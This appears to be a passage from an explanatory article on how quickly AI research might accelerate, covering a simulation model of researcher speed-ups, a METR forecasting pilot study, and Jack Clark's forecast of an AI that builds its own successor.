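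In his simulations, the superintelligent researcher's advantage over an ordinary one ranged from 1.8 to 8.9 times. A perfect researcher needed 902 units of time when each test was slow, as in laboratory work, and 9.4 when tests were a hundred times quicker. When some steps in the digital setting also required slow official approval, the superintelligent researcher's advantage fell from 8.6 to 2.8 times.

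The cap of 9 follows from the values Luuk chose, and nobody knows the right values for real scientists. The superintelligent researcher was up to 82 times faster than one who almost always picked at random. The model also doesn't allow for a clever AI inventing a quicker test or replacing an experiment with a calculation.

More important for the question of speed, the model assumes that thinking takes no time, so an AI that ran a thousand times faster but made no better choices would not finish its research any sooner. This assumption is fairly accurate for fields where scientists spend nearly all their time waiting for results, but not for mathematics, where most of the work is thinking. AI research falls somewhere between the two.

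### What forecasters expected

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) directly estimated the probability that effective compute would start growing three times as fast by 2029. Cunningham and colleagues report that the experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%.

The question was about a particular year, so a low answer may mean that the forecaster expected automated research to come later, or to come by then but have little effect. The answers are therefore only indirect evidence about how quickly AI would improve once it reached human level. They also predate most of the evidence on AI coding from 2026.

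In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI able to build its own successor without human help. This forecast about automation is much bolder, and Clark's company is trying to build such systems. But he did not specify how quickly the AI must build its successor, so one that took as long as a laboratory full of people does today would count.
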